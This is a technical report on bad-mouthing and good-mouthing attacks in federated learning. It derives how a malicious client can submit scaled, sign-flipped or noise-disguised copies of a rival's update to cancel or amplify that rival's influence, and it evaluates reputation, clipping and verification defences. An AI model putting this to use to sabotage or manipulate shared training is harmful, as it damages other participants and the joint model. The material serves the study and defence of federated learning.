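# Bad-mouthing and good-mouthing attacks on federated averaging

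## Federated averaging and its sample-count weights

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and do not share. Each party, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a server the resulting change, called its update. The server combines the updates and applies the result to the shared model, called the global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the approach in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They also introduced federated averaging (FedAvg), in which the server averages the updates, weighting each client's by the number of samples it trained on. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) still describes FedAvg as the most widely used rule of its kind.

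In a bad-mouthing attack, one client submits an update designed to reduce the influence of another chosen client, the victim. In a good-mouthing attack, the attacker designs the update to increase that influence, and the "victim" may be an accomplice. "Influence" can mean several things in federated learning, and an attack that succeeds under one meaning can fail completely under another.

### Who trains models this way

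McMahan and colleagues at Google developed federated averaging with phones in mind, since these hold photos and typed messages that users would not want to upload. Much of the recent activity is among companies and public institutions. Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* describes a group of nine drug companies for which Apheris, a software firm, runs the federated training. Five of them (AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda) jointly fine-tuned OpenFold3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and the molecules bound to them. They used more than 20,000 private structures and finished in under ten weeks. Apheris reports that the resulting model beat every public model tested and every version fine-tuned on a single company's data. AstraZeneca and three of those five are now training a second model to predict how tightly small molecules bind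 to proteins.

Banks are at an earlier stage. Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, ran trials with 13 banks on ten million artificial transactions. The jointly trained model was twice as effective at spotting known fraud as models trained on one institution's data, and Swift planned a second phase with real transactions. In government, *From Pilots to Production* (2026) reports on training a large language model across three laboratories of the US National Nuclear Security Administration.

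Many of these participants compete with each other. The drug companies in the Apheris network sell into the same markets, and those that take part in a project all own the resulting model, so a company that contributes unusually good data also improves its rivals' tools. BioCentury's *Federated learning requires more than big tech infrastructure* (2026) gives this as a reason it remains unclear how far participation will spread. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, use the word "co-opetition" for MELLODDY, an earlier drug-discovery project in which competing companies also trained together. They point out that a dishonest participant in such a project may not want to damage the model, since it wants the model too. It may instead want to gain a larger share of the reward or lower a competitor's standing.

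### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds, and each round has the same four steps.

1. The server sends the current global model to the clients taking part. With thousands of phones it picks a random fraction of them; in a consortium of five companies it would normally use all five.
2. Each client trains its copy for a short while on its own data, perhaps for one pass over the data or only a few steps.
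3. Each client returns its update, together with the number of samples it used.
4. The server averages the updates, changes the global model accordingly, and starts the next round.

The OpenFold3 project followed this pattern on a large scale. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* explains that the server combined the companies' work after every ten training steps, because the model was too big to send more often over the available connections. Each round had to wait for the slowest company to report. Even with no attacker involved, Apheris accepted this delay mainly so that every company would contribute equally and a faster one would not bias the model towards its own data.

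Depending on the system, a client's update is either a gradient or the whole retrained model. A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, which can be written as a vector w. The gradient is a vector of the same length that gives the direction in which the model's error on some data rises fastest, so training moves w a small step the opposite way. *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents both versions and gives each client the same weight in both.

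For a single training step the versions are identical. Suppose client k computes the gradient g_k and takes a step of size η (the learning rate), so that its local model becomes w − η g_k. If the server averages these local models with weights p_k that add up to one, it gets

Σ p_k (w − η g_k) = w − η Σ p_k g_k

where Σ means a sum over all clients. The right-hand side is the old global model moved by the average gradient. When a client takes several steps before reporting, g_k can stand for its total movement, with the sign reversed and divided by η, and the same line of algebra holds. An attack on averaged gradients therefore carries over to averaged models, and "update" and "submitted gradient" can be used for the same vector g_k.

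### The formula and the reason for its weights

Let n_k be the number of samples client k trained on, and N the total over all clients in the round. Federated averaging computes

aggregate = Σ p_k g_k, with p_k = n_k / N.

The coefficient p_k is the client's assigned weight. A client with a tenth of the samples gets a weight of 0.1.

McMahan and colleagues did not choose these weights as a reward for bringing more data. The weights follow from what the server is trying to minimise. Suppose someone could pool all N samples in one place. The natural goal would be to make the average loss over the pool as small as possible, the loss being a number that measures the model's error on one sample. Call that average f(w), and call the average loss over client k's own samples F_k(w). The client's samples then have a total loss of n_k F_k(w). Adding up these totals and dividing by N gives

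f(w) = Σ (n_k / N) F_k(w).

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the gradient of the pooled loss is Σ (n_k / N) g_k, which is what the server computes. The server therefore takes the same step it would take if it had all the data, without access to any of it.

Flower's *What is Federated Learning?*, a tutorial for a widely used open-source framework, makes the same point in terms of individual examples. If one client has 10 examples and another has 100, a plain average gives both clients equal weight, so each of the 10 examples influences the model ten times as much as each of the 100. Weighting by sample count gives every example equal influence, and so deliberately gives more influence to clients with more examples.

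The match with pooled training is exact only when every client takes part and each computes one gradient over all its data. In practice, clients take many local steps because sending updates is slow compared with computing them. On a word-prediction task with more than 500,000 clients, McMahan and colleagues needed 820 rounds to reach a target accuracy with one gradient per round, and 35 rounds with federated averaging. However, each client's later steps start from a model that has already drifted towards its own data. In a test on lines from Shakespeare's plays, very long local training made the global model stall or get worse. The weights are still n_k/N when clients take many local steps, although the argument for them then holds only approximately.

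Nothing in the formula measures quality. Three hundred mislabelled samples earn the same weight as three hundred good ones.

### Similar and dissimilar clients

The effect of one client losing influence depends on how its data compare with everyone else's. If samples were assigned to clients at random, each client's loss F_k would equal the pooled loss f on average. Researchers call this the independent and identically distributed (IID) case. In the non-IID case, the clients' data differ systematically, and F_k may be a very poor guide to f. Federated learning is usually non-IID because, for example, people type different things into their phones and drug companies work on different proteins.

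McMahan and colleagues tested both cases on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 100 clients holding 600 images each. In the IID case, they shuffled the images before distributing them. In the non-IID case, they first sorted the images by digit, so most clients held examples of only two digits. With five local passes per round and small batches, training reached 99 percent accuracy in 20 rounds on the shuffled data and 229 rounds on the sorted data.

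The averaging identity above holds in both cases because it doesn't depend on how samples are distributed among clients. The cases differ in whether clients can substitute for each other. In the shuffled version, the clients' gradients point in roughly the same direction, so if one client's contribution vanished, the other 99 would supply nearly the same information. In a small non-IID federation, the victim may hold the only examples of some digit or family of proteins, and a model that stops learning from that client may never get them right. Bad-mouthing should therefore harm the global model most where clients differ most, which is also where a consortium has the most to gain from training together.

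### The server takes the count on trust

The server never sees the training data, so it cannot count the samples and instead uses the number each client reports. In Flower's *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.fedavg* (2025), the server by default reads each client's weight from the "num-examples" field in that client's reply. Google's TensorFlow Federated library also weights clients by number of examples unless the developer chooses otherwise, according to TensorFlow's *tff.learning.algorithms.build_weighted_fed_avg*.

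Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) note in *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients* that the sample counts clients report are hard to verify. A client that lies about its count changes the weights directly. This is a different attack from crafting an update, so this report covers it separately later and assumes until then that every count is true.

### Three things that influence can mean

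A small federation makes the distinctions concrete. It has four clients and 1,000 samples, and it will serve for the later examples as well.

| Client | Samples | Assigned weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker (a) | 100 | 0.1 |
| Victim (v) | 300 | 0.3 |
| Client b | 400 | 0.4 |
| Client c | 200 | 0.2 |

If everyone is honest, the server computes

aggregate = 0.1 g_a + 0.3 g_v + 0.4 g_b + 0.2 g_c.

The victim's influence might mean its assigned weight, 0.3, by which the server multiplies the victim's update. Anyone who knows the sample counts can calculate this weight before training starts.

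It might instead mean the victim's net pull, the total coefficient on g_v once the attacker's submission has been written out. With honest clients the net pull is also 0.3. The two differ when the attacker builds its submission from the victim's update, because the aggregate then contains g_v twice, once from the victim and once, with either sign, inside the attacker's term. Besides the victim's own term, net pull counts only such deliberate copies. Two honest clients with similar data will send similar updates that loosely reinforce each other, but this doesn't change either client's net pull.

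The third meaning is credit. A consortium that wants to pay or rank its members needs a contribution score, which estimates how much each one helped. In a simple method called leave-one-out, the server measures how good the model is with all the updates and again without client k's, and the difference is client k's score. Removing the victim in the example leaves 700 samples, so the other three weights become 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7. If accuracy on the server's test data is 90 percent with the victim and 84 percent without, the victim scores 6 points.

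Pejo and colleagues also describe the Shapley value, a more computationally demanding method from game theory. It averages the gain from adding client k over every group of the other clients, which makes it fairer when clients' data overlap. Two clients with identical data would each score close to zero under leave-one-out, because removing either one barely affects the model, while the Shapley value splits the credit between them. The number of groups grows exponentially, from 16 for four clients (counting the empty group) to more than a million for twenty, so practical systems approximate the value.

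The server can keep averaging by sample count and use contribution scores only to divide the money. A client can then have a large assigned weight and a poor score, or the reverse.

In plain federated averaging, the assigned weight n_k/N does not depend on the submitted gradients, so an attacker cannot raise or lower the victim's assigned weight by submitting a different gradient. In the example, the weights remain 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 whatever vector the attacker submits. The attacker can still change the victim's net pull, but only through the vector that its own weight of 0.1 multiplies.

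In federated averaging, a malicious gradient therefore cannot "reduce the victim's weight" if "weight" means the coefficient the server assigns. It can do so under aggregation rules that compute the weights from the gradients. Even under plain averaging, an attacker can affect the victim's contribution score, which compares the model with and without the victim. The attacker's submission is part of both models, so it can change the difference between them without changing any assigned weight.

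## Where the names come from: false ratings in reputation systems

The terms "bad-mouthing" and "good-mouthing" come from systems in which participants openly rate each other. In an online marketplace, buyers rate sellers, and later buyers rely on a seller's average rating, or reputation, to decide whether to trust it. Dellarocas (2000), in *Mechanisms for Coping with Unfair Ratings and Discriminatory Behavior*, pointed out that these averages lose their predictive value when buyers conspire to give unfair ratings. A seller might recruit friends to praise it (ballot stuffing) or people to complain about a competitor (bad-mouthing).

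Dellarocas also considered sellers who treat some buyers well and others badly. Such a seller gets conflicting ratings even if every buyer is honest, so a marketplace can't assume an unusual rating is a lie. Federated learning has a similar problem, because an honest client with unusual data sends unusual updates.

Peer-to-peer and wireless networks have the same problem, except that every participant is both a rater and a target. In some wireless networks, devices forward each other's messages and warn their neighbours about devices that fail to do so. A malicious device can falsely accuse a reliable one, and other devices will then route traffic around it. Some designs prevent bad-mouthing by letting devices share only favourable reports, but good-mouthing remains possible.

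### Definitions

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *TrustGuard*, a system for predicting trust between members of a network, define the attacks as follows:

- **Bad-mouthing:** a malicious participant gives bad ratings to damage the reputation of a well-behaved one.
- **Good-mouthing:** a malicious participant gives good ratings to raise another's reputation. Wang and colleagues treat "ballot stuffing" as a synonym.
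- **Collusion:** several attackers bad-mouth or good-mouth together. Wang and colleagues tested their system against this version because it does more damage than a lone attacker.
- **On-off attack:** a participant alternates between good and bad behaviour to avoid detection.

An on-off attack is a pattern over time, and the bad behaviour may consist of bad-mouthing or good-mouthing. In federated learning, researchers have mostly simulated on-off attackers who protect their own reputation. A worker in *Reliable Federated Learning for Mobile Networks* (2019) performs well in six tasks to build trust. In *FLARE* (2025), one type of attacker sends honest updates 70 percent of the time and malicious ones the rest of the time.

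False ratings are common in practice. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by Yelp, the review site, that about 16 percent of its restaurant ratings were dishonest.

### How far a false rating moves an average

Suppose four honest buyers rate a seller 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The seller's reputation is their average, 0.85. False ratings change it as follows:

| False ratings added | Reputation |
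|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| One rating of 0 | 0.68 |
| One rating of 1 | 0.88 |
| Three ratings of 0 | 0.49 |

In general, if m honest ratings average r and c colluders all give the rating x, the average moves by

c (x − r) / (m + c).

The attackers' effect grows with their share of the raters and with the distance between their rating and the honest average. A good seller is therefore much easier to harm than to help. A single rating of 0 lowers this seller's score by 0.17, while a single rating of 1 raises it by only 0.03. The lower score would also put the seller behind a competitor whose honest average is 0.75.

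The median, or middle value, limits the damage. With three false zeros it is still 0.8, but it drops to 0 if the colluders outnumber the honest raters. Wang and colleagues also assume that most participants are honest. Their defence gives more weight to links between similar participants and ignores links between very dissimilar ones. They justify this with data from two Bitcoin trading networks, in which about 90 and 94 percent of links join similar members. Assuming that links join similar members is riskier in a federation whose members joined because their data differ.

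### Ratings that set the weights in federated learning

Some variants of federated averaging have ratings that attackers can falsify, although the ordinary version has none. *Decentral and Incentivized Federated Learning Frameworks* (2022), a literature review, lists experiments on "reputation tampering", in which attackers good-mouth their accomplices in the original sense by giving them perfect scores.

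Von der Assen, Hunkeler and colleagues (2024), in *Reputation System based on Distributed Ledger to Secure Decentralized Federated Learning*, built a system in which ratings directly determine each participant's weight. It has no central server. Participants, or nodes, send their models to each other, and each node does its own averaging. They record their ratings on a shared ledger that no single node can alter. In each round:

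1. A node compares its own model with each model it receives, using cosine similarity. This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors: 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
2. The node cubes each similarity and writes the result to the ledger as its rating of the sender. Cubing widens the gaps, since similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 become about 0.73 and 0.13.
3. A program on the ledger averages the ratings each sender has received from nodes that exchanged models with it. This average is the sender's reputation.
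4. The node divides each reputation by the total, so that the results add up to one, and uses them as weights to average the models.

Sample counts play no part, so a false rating, unlike a false gradient in plain federated averaging, can lower the victim's assigned weight.

Between steps 3 and 4, the program penalises outliers, on the theory that widely differing reputations may be a sign of an attack. The penalty applies only if the standard deviation of the reputations is at least 5. If a node's reputation is d standard deviations above or below the median, and d is at least 1, the program divides that reputation by (2d)². A node two standard deviations away loses fifteen-sixteenths of its reputation. An accomplice that receives too much praise can also trigger the penalty.

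### The badmouthing experiment

Von der Assen and colleagues tested the system with ten nodes that trained a small neural network for ten rounds on the MNIST digits, which were unevenly distributed among them. Reputations were stable and nearly equal until round five, when the attackers began submitting random ratings. These disturbed every node's reputation, but the attackers' reputations fell to zero and the honest nodes stopped using the attackers' models. The paper does not give the number of attackers.

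It is unclear why the attackers lost their reputations, because the published rule penalises nodes that receive unusual ratings but has no step that penalises nodes for giving them. The result shows that the system coped with this attack, but is weak evidence that the system can generally identify nodes that give false ratings.

Rating at random is also a mild form of bad-mouthing, because the attacker doesn't target any particular node. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 100 and each of the ten nodes would honestly rate every other node at 80. An attacker who picks ratings at random gives 50 on average, which lowers the average rating of each other node by about 3 points. Their weights barely change because their ratings all fall by about the same amount.

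Now suppose two attackers rate one victim 0 from the start and rate everyone else honestly. The victim's average falls to 62, while the others stay at 80. The standard deviation is 5.3, just enough to activate the penalty, and the victim is 3.3 standard deviations from the median. The program divides the victim's reputation by 44, leaving 1.4, which reduces the victim's weight from 10 percent to 0.2 percent. Without the penalty, the weight would have fallen only to 8 percent, so the defence causes almost all the damage.

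In a real federation, honest reputations would vary more, which would usually make the victim a less extreme outlier and the penalty smaller. Even so, the example shows that ratings aimed at a chosen node are the more dangerous case, and the experiment did not test them. Von der Assen and colleagues use "badmouthing" both for lowering honest nodes' reputations and for raising malicious ones'.

Their separate test of corrupted models showed that ratings can mislead even when every node reports them truthfully. Four malicious nodes added noise to their models, and the corrupted models resembled each other. The malicious nodes reported the similarities they measured, so they rated each other higher than the honest nodes rated each other.

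### Limiting or checking the ratings

One way to limit false ratings is to give them only part of the say. In Marroqui Penalva, Martínez Beltrán and colleagues (2025), in *RepuNet*, each node first scores its neighbours itself, using measures such as model similarity and delays in sending models. It then combines this score with the average rating from other nodes:

reputation = η × own score + (1 − η) × average rating from others

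where η is a number between 0 and 1. If η is 0.7, a node that scores a neighbour at 0.9 will still give it a reputation of 0.63 when every other node rates it 0. The reputation determines the neighbour's weight, and below a threshold the node discards the neighbour's model altogether. Marroqui Penalva and colleagues tested corrupted models, delays and message flooding, but not false ratings.

Another approach is to make ratings checkable. *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) assigns each update to a small committee of other participants, called validators, who vote on whether to accept it. A bad-mouthing validator votes to reject valid updates. To expose such votes, each participant publishes the size of its update in each layer of the model, and each validator publishes the figures behind its vote, so anyone can recompute the part of the vote that depends on size. The validator also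 compares the update's direction with that of other updates, but outsiders can't check this from the public figures. If the validator rejects an update, the sender can demand the underlying data.

Abed and colleagues tested the system with 20 participants, of whom 3, 6 or 9 voted against every update they reviewed. In each case the system removed all the bad-mouthers and no honest participants. Accuracy stayed between 75.8 and 76.8 percent, compared with 77.6 percent without attackers. When six bad-mouthers joined four participants who sent corrupted updates designed to look normal, the system again removed all six bad-mouthers, but it also suspended four honest participants, and accuracy fell to 67.7 percent.

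These bad-mouthers were easy to catch because their votes contradicted their own published figures. A more careful attacker could publish a false figure for direction, which would go unnoticed unless the victim challenged it.

### When the false statement is a gradient

In *Attacks against Federated Learning Defense Systems and their Mitigation*, Lewis, Varadharajan and Noman (2023) use "good mouthing" and "bad mouthing" for attacks that involve only submitted updates, not ratings. They studied defences that scale down a client's update if it looks anomalous. Whether an update looks anomalous depends on the other updates, so an attacker can change how the defence treats a victim's update by changing its own update.

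The terminology is still unsettled. Abed and colleagues cite this work for the term "bad-mouthing" but apply it to false votes. Similar attacks have other names. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, describes a "mimic" attack, in which malicious clients copy one honest client's update and so amplify its influence.

This kind of attack is still possible in a system without ratings. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (Bouchiha and Blanc, 2026) describes a system that bases a participant's reputation on how well their updates agree with everyone else's over time, rather than on ratings from other participants. Nobody can submit a false rating, but the system still judges the victim by comparison with other participants' updates, including the attacker's.

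A false gradient is harder to recognise than a false rating. A rating of 0 on a ledger shows who rated whom, and anyone can compare it with the target's other ratings. A gradient contains no record of its target, and it can affect the victim only through its direction relative to the victim's gradient.

The server also can't check a gradient the way participants in PoCQ check a vote, because it would need the attacker's private training data. Ratings have a lowest possible value, but an attacker can make a gradient as long as it likes unless the server restricts its length. A gradient that points directly against the victim's doesn't prove an attack, since an honest client with very different data could send the same one.

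## How one client's gradient cancels or reinforces another's

Under plain federated averaging, an attacker can change the victim's influence only through the attacker's own term in the server's sum. The most direct way is to send a multiple of the victim's update, g_v. We assume for now that the attacker knows g_v before sending its own update, though this is rarely easy to arrange.

### The net-pull formula

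The attacker discards the update it computed from its own data and instead submits

g_a = c g_v + e

where c is a number the attacker chooses (it has nothing to do with the client labelled c) and e is a vector of random noise. Putting this into the average and collecting the terms that contain g_v gives

aggregate = (p_v + c p_a) g_v + p_a e + the other clients' terms.

The coefficient on g_v is the victim's net pull:

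net pull = p_v + c p_a.

The other clients' updates do not appear in it, so the attacker needs only the victim's update and the ratio of the two weights to choose c. In the four-client federation, where the attacker's weight is 0.1 and the victim's is 0.3, the main cases are:

| Attacker's submission | c | Victim's net pull | Total of all clients' coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own honest update | – | 0.3 | 1.0 |
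| Copy | +1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Plain sign flip | −1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Full cancellation | −3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Reversal | −5 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

In a sign flip, the attacker sends −g_v, the negative of the victim's update. The server weights the victim's update by 0.3 and the attacker's by 0.1, so their sum is 0.2g_v. The flip removes a third of the victim's contribution because the attacker has a third as many samples. An attacker with as many samples as the victim would cancel the contribution completely, and one with more would reverse it.

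To cancel the victim exactly, the attacker sets the net pull to zero and solves for c:

c = −p_v / p_a = −0.3 / 0.1 = −3.

Each client's weight is its sample count divided by the same total, so an attacker with n_a samples cancels a victim with n_v samples by sending −n_v/n_a times the victim's vector. A client with 10 samples could therefore cancel one with 300, but it would have to send a vector 30 times as long as the victim's.

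A positive c produces good-mouthing. Sending a copy of the victim's update (c = 1) raises the victim's net pull to 0.4, and c = 3 would raise it to 0.6. A victim colluding with the attacker could reach 0.4 alone by multiplying its own update by 4/3. A second client helps when the server limits the length of updates, because the victim can then no longer lengthen its own.

When clients send whole models, an attacker cancels a victim's update by reversing the victim's change to the global model. If the global model is w and the victim returns w_v, the attacker sends w − (w_v − w). Sending −w_v instead would shrink the global model by about a fifth in one round if the attacker had a tenth of the averaging weight, since 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Reinforcing the update is simpler, because the attacker can just send a copy of w_v.

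### What the model learns instead

Each honest gradient is the gradient of that client's average loss, F_k. If the attacker uses the same c in every round, and leaving noise aside, the server is no longer minimising the pooled loss. It is minimising

(0.3 + 0.1c) F_v + 0.4 F_b + 0.2 F_c.

Multiplying the first coefficient by the 1,000 samples gives 300 + 100c, the number of samples the victim appears to have. This number is 200 after a plain flip and 400 after a copy. Under full cancellation, the server trains as if the victim had never joined. In every case, the attacker's own data contribute nothing to the update. These results, like the match between federated averaging and pooled training, are exact only if every client takes part and computes one gradient per round.

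Suppose a model has a single parameter, and each client's loss is half the squared distance between the parameter and that client's optimum. The optimum is 10 for the victim and 0 for every other client. If all clients are honest, training settles at the weighted average of the optima, which is 3. If an attacker flips the sign of the victim's gradient and submits the result, training settles at 2.5 instead. Copying the victim's gradient moves the result to 4, and cancelling it completely moves the result to 0.

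The attacker also prefers 0, so full cancellation gives it the model it wants. Bad-mouthing can therefore benefit a participant that cares about the model, provided its data resemble those of the remaining clients. Overshooting does not benefit it, because with c = −5 training settles at −5, which is worse for everyone, and with c = −9 or below the parameter diverges.

The example assumes that no single model minimises every client's loss. A large neural network may be able to fit all the clients' data at once, and then reducing the victim's coefficient from 0.3 to 0.2 does not change the best solution. In that case a plain flip mainly slows down learning from the victim. Full cancellation still matters, because the sum then no longer pushes the model to fit data that only the victim holds.

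The attacker also has to keep attacking, because once it stops, the server minimises the original loss again, and in the example the parameter drifts back towards 3. Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems*, note that the damage from a single client that takes control of the average lasts only a few rounds after the attack, and possibly only one. They add that having many clients and selecting them well can limit the long-term effect. If a server picks a random tenth of its phones each round, an attacker will be present in only about one in ten of the victim's rounds. In a consortium where every client takes part in every round, the attacker can act in all of them.

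### What disappears with the attacker's own update

Let h be the honest update that the attacker would otherwise have sent. The attack changes the aggregate by

p_a (c g_v + e − h).

The attacker adds a multiple of the victim's update while removing its own, so the net effect comes only from the addition.

The last column of the first table shows one effect of this. Full cancellation leaves the server with 0.4 g_b + 0.2 g_c. If clients b and c had trained alone, the step would have had the same direction but been 67 percent longer. If all four clients have similar data, so that their updates are nearly the same, the attack does little more than lower the learning rate, since the model still moves in the right direction but covers only 60 percent of the distance.

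How much the model still learns about the victim's data depends on how similar the clients are. A small training step lowers the loss on the victim's data roughly in proportion to the dot product of the aggregate with g_v (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results). Suppose every honest update has length 1 and every pair has the same cosine similarity. Leaving noise aside, the dot products are:

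| Attacker's submission | Cosine 0 | Cosine 0.5 | Cosine 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own honest update | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Copy | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Plain sign flip | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Full cancellation | 0 | 0.30 | 0.54 |

When the updates are unrelated (cosine 0), these figures equal the net pull. When they are similar, the model keeps learning about the victim's data even at a net pull of zero, because clients b and c push it in similar directions. At a cosine of 0.5, the attacker would need c = −6 to stop that progress, which makes the victim's net pull −0.3. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) describes a version of this attack aimed at every client, in which the attacker makes the average perpendicular to the mean of the honest gradients, so training should stall.

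The table also shows that harming is easier than helping, as it was with ratings. At a cosine of 0.5, the victim loses 0.15 from a flip and gains only 0.05 from a copy. The attacker's honest update would already have moved the model partly in the victim's direction. A copy adds slightly to that help, while a flip removes it and also pushes the model the opposite way.

The attack also slows the model's progress on the attacker's own data. At a cosine of 0.5, that progress falls from 0.55 to 0.40 with a plain flip and to 0.30 with full cancellation. If the attacker's data are unlike anyone else's, the model stops learning about them completely. This could be a serious drawback for a drug company that joined to get a model that works on its own proteins.

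If update length is not limited, an attacker can cancel the victim's update and still contribute its own by sending h + c g_v, its honest update plus a multiple of the victim's. The net coefficient on g_v is the same as if the attacker had sent c g_v alone, but the aggregate also includes 0.1 h. If h and g_v have unit length and a cosine similarity of 0.5, then at c = −3 the vector h + c g_v has length 2.6, which is shorter than −3 g_v alone.

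### What the noise does and costs

Two honest clients that train on different data will almost never send identical or exactly opposite updates, so a server that compared submissions would notice either immediately. The noise vector e makes the match inexact.

Let each entry of e be an independent random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and let d be the number of parameters in the model. The server multiplies the noise by p_a, so each entry of p_a e has an expected square of p_a²σ². Adding up all d entries gives the expected squared norm (length) of what the noise adds to the aggregate:

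p_a² σ² d.

The noise also turns the submission away from the victim's update. In a model with many parameters, random noise is nearly perpendicular to any given vector, so the squared lengths of c g_v and e simply add. Writing ‖g_v‖ for the norm of the victim's update, the cosine between the submission and the victim's update is about

c‖g_v‖ / √(c²‖g_v‖² + σ²d).

If a victim's update has norm 1 in a model with 10,000 parameters and σ is 0.01, then σ²d = 1, so the noise has the same norm as the update. A noisy copy has a cosine of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with the victim's update, which is an angle of 45 degrees. A plain flip has a cosine of −0.71. A full cancellation with c = −3 has a cosine of −0.95, because the same noise changes the direction of a longer vector less.

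In this example, the noise adds a vector of length 0.1 to the aggregate, a third as long as the victim's own term. Its typical component along g_v is only 0.001, so the victim's net pull stays at 0.4 for a copy and 0.2 for a flip. The noise that disguises the copy or flip also moves the model slightly in random directions.

Much of this random movement cancels out, so over 100 rounds, independent noise vectors of length 0.1 add up to a vector of length about 1. If g_v kept the same direction and length, a net pull of 0.4 would add up to 40 over the same period. The noise matters more towards the end of training, when honest updates shrink but noise of a fixed size does not. *SoK* similarly attributes the effect of submitting pure noise to honest updates varying less as the model converges.

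The effect of a given σ depends on the size of the model. In a model with a million parameters, σ = 0.01 makes the noise ten times as long as the victim's update. The cosine between a copy and the victim's update drops to 0.1, and the noise in the aggregate becomes as long as an honest update. *Federated Behavioural Planes* (2024) scales the noise to the spread of the model's parameters instead of using a fixed σ. In that paper, the attacker sends back the previous global model with noise added, which corresponds to c = 0.

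Researchers have studied copying with added noise mainly as a form of laziness. *Blockchain Assisted Decentralized Federated Learning (BLADE-FL)* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2021) considers a system without a central server, in which every client broadcasts its trained model to all the others. A lazy client can avoid the computation by taking another client's model, adding noise to disguise the copy, and broadcasting the result as its own. This is the c = +1 submission, except that the lazy client doesn't care whom it copies. The paper derives an upper bound on the loss of the final model that depends on the number of lazy clients and the strength of their noise.

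*When Federated Learning Meets Blockchain* (2020) reports an experiment in which 6 of 20 clients were lazy. Performance fell by 22.1 percent on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and by 19.6 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs of objects and animals. These figures do not isolate the effect of the noise, because the system also lost the training those six clients would have done.

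The same paper proposes a defense specifically against copied models. A client adds a faint pseudo-random sequence to its model before sharing it, and checking other models for that sequence exposes copies. The detection rate was nearly 100 percent when the model's parameters had about twice the power of the added sequence. However, honest clients using this defense also add noise to the shared model.

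### When the server limits the length of updates

Full cancellation requires a submission three times as long as the victim's update. A common precaution is norm clipping, in which the server shortens any update above a maximum length without changing its direction.

Suppose the maximum is the norm of the victim's update, and attackers send only multiples of that update, with or without noise. Then c cannot go below −1 or above +1. If several attackers have a total weight of P, the lowest net pull they can achieve is

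p_v − P,

so full cancellation requires P to be at least p_v. In other words, the attackers together need at least as many samples as the victim.

In the four-client federation, the attacker alone can reduce the victim's net pull only to 0.2. If it recruits client c, whose weight of 0.2 brings their total to 0.3, and both send −g_v, they cancel the victim exactly. The aggregate becomes 0.4 g_b, so the model learns from only one of the four clients, which is a poor result for attackers who also want a good model. Each attacker can add its honest update h to −g_v only if h resembles g_v. When every honest update has length 1, h − g_v stays within the limit only if the cosine between h and g_v is at least 0.5. At higher cosines, the coefficient on g_v could even go below −1, but h would offset the extra opposition, so the model would learn no less about the victim's data than when the attackers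 send −g_v.

Noise makes the requirement stricter because it uses up some of the permitted length. In the earlier example, a plain flip with noise has length 1.41. The server shortens it to 1, which reduces c from −1 to −0.71 and leaves the victim with a net pull of 0.23. Attackers who all added this much noise would need a total weight of 0.42 to cancel the victim's gradient.

In practice the server would choose one maximum for everyone, and the victim's update may be shorter or longer. If the maximum is L and the victim's update is shorter, the attackers need

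P ≥ p_v ‖g_v‖ / L.

A victim whose update is half the permitted length is easier to cancel, because the attackers need a total weight of only 0.15. If the victim's update is longer than L, the server shortens it too, and the attackers again need a total weight of p_v. But the shortening has already reduced the victim's influence. If its update has length 2 and L is 1, clipping halves its pull from 0.3 to 0.15 even without an attack. Clients with unusual data may well send longer updates than the rest, since the global model fits their data badly, so a strict limit can have part of the effect of a bad-mouthing attack.

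Gupta, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need*, describe norm clipping as an earlier proposal that assumes attackers lengthen their updates. A server can also discard long updates. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering*, compare each update's norm with the median norm. They apply a strict upper limit and a loose lower one, reasoning that a short update can do little harm.

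If all honest updates have similar lengths, a filter on update length would discard a submission of −3 g_v. If the server then rescaled the remaining weights to add up to one, the victim's weight would rise from 0.3 to 0.33, and the attack would backfire. A plain flip (−g_v) has the same length as the victim's update, so a length limit alone will not catch it.

### Where the parts came from

Each part of the construction comes from attacks on the whole model. In the usual sign-flipping attack, as Gupta and colleagues define it, a malicious client reverses its own update and keeps the length the same. *SoK* also allows the client to multiply the reversed update by a constant. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) notes that this attacker doesn't need to know anyone else's update. It trains in the direction that increases the loss.

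In the four-client federation, this ordinary sign flip changes the attacker's own term from 0.1 h to −0.1 h and leaves the victim's net pull at 0.3. If the clients' data are similar, the attack still slows learning on the victim's data, but it also slows learning on the data of clients b and c. To target the victim specifically, an attacker has to flip the victim's update.

The additive-noise attack has a similar history. Gupta and colleagues describe a client that adds random noise to its own update to make the global model worse. In the construction above, the noise has a different purpose and damages the model as a side effect.

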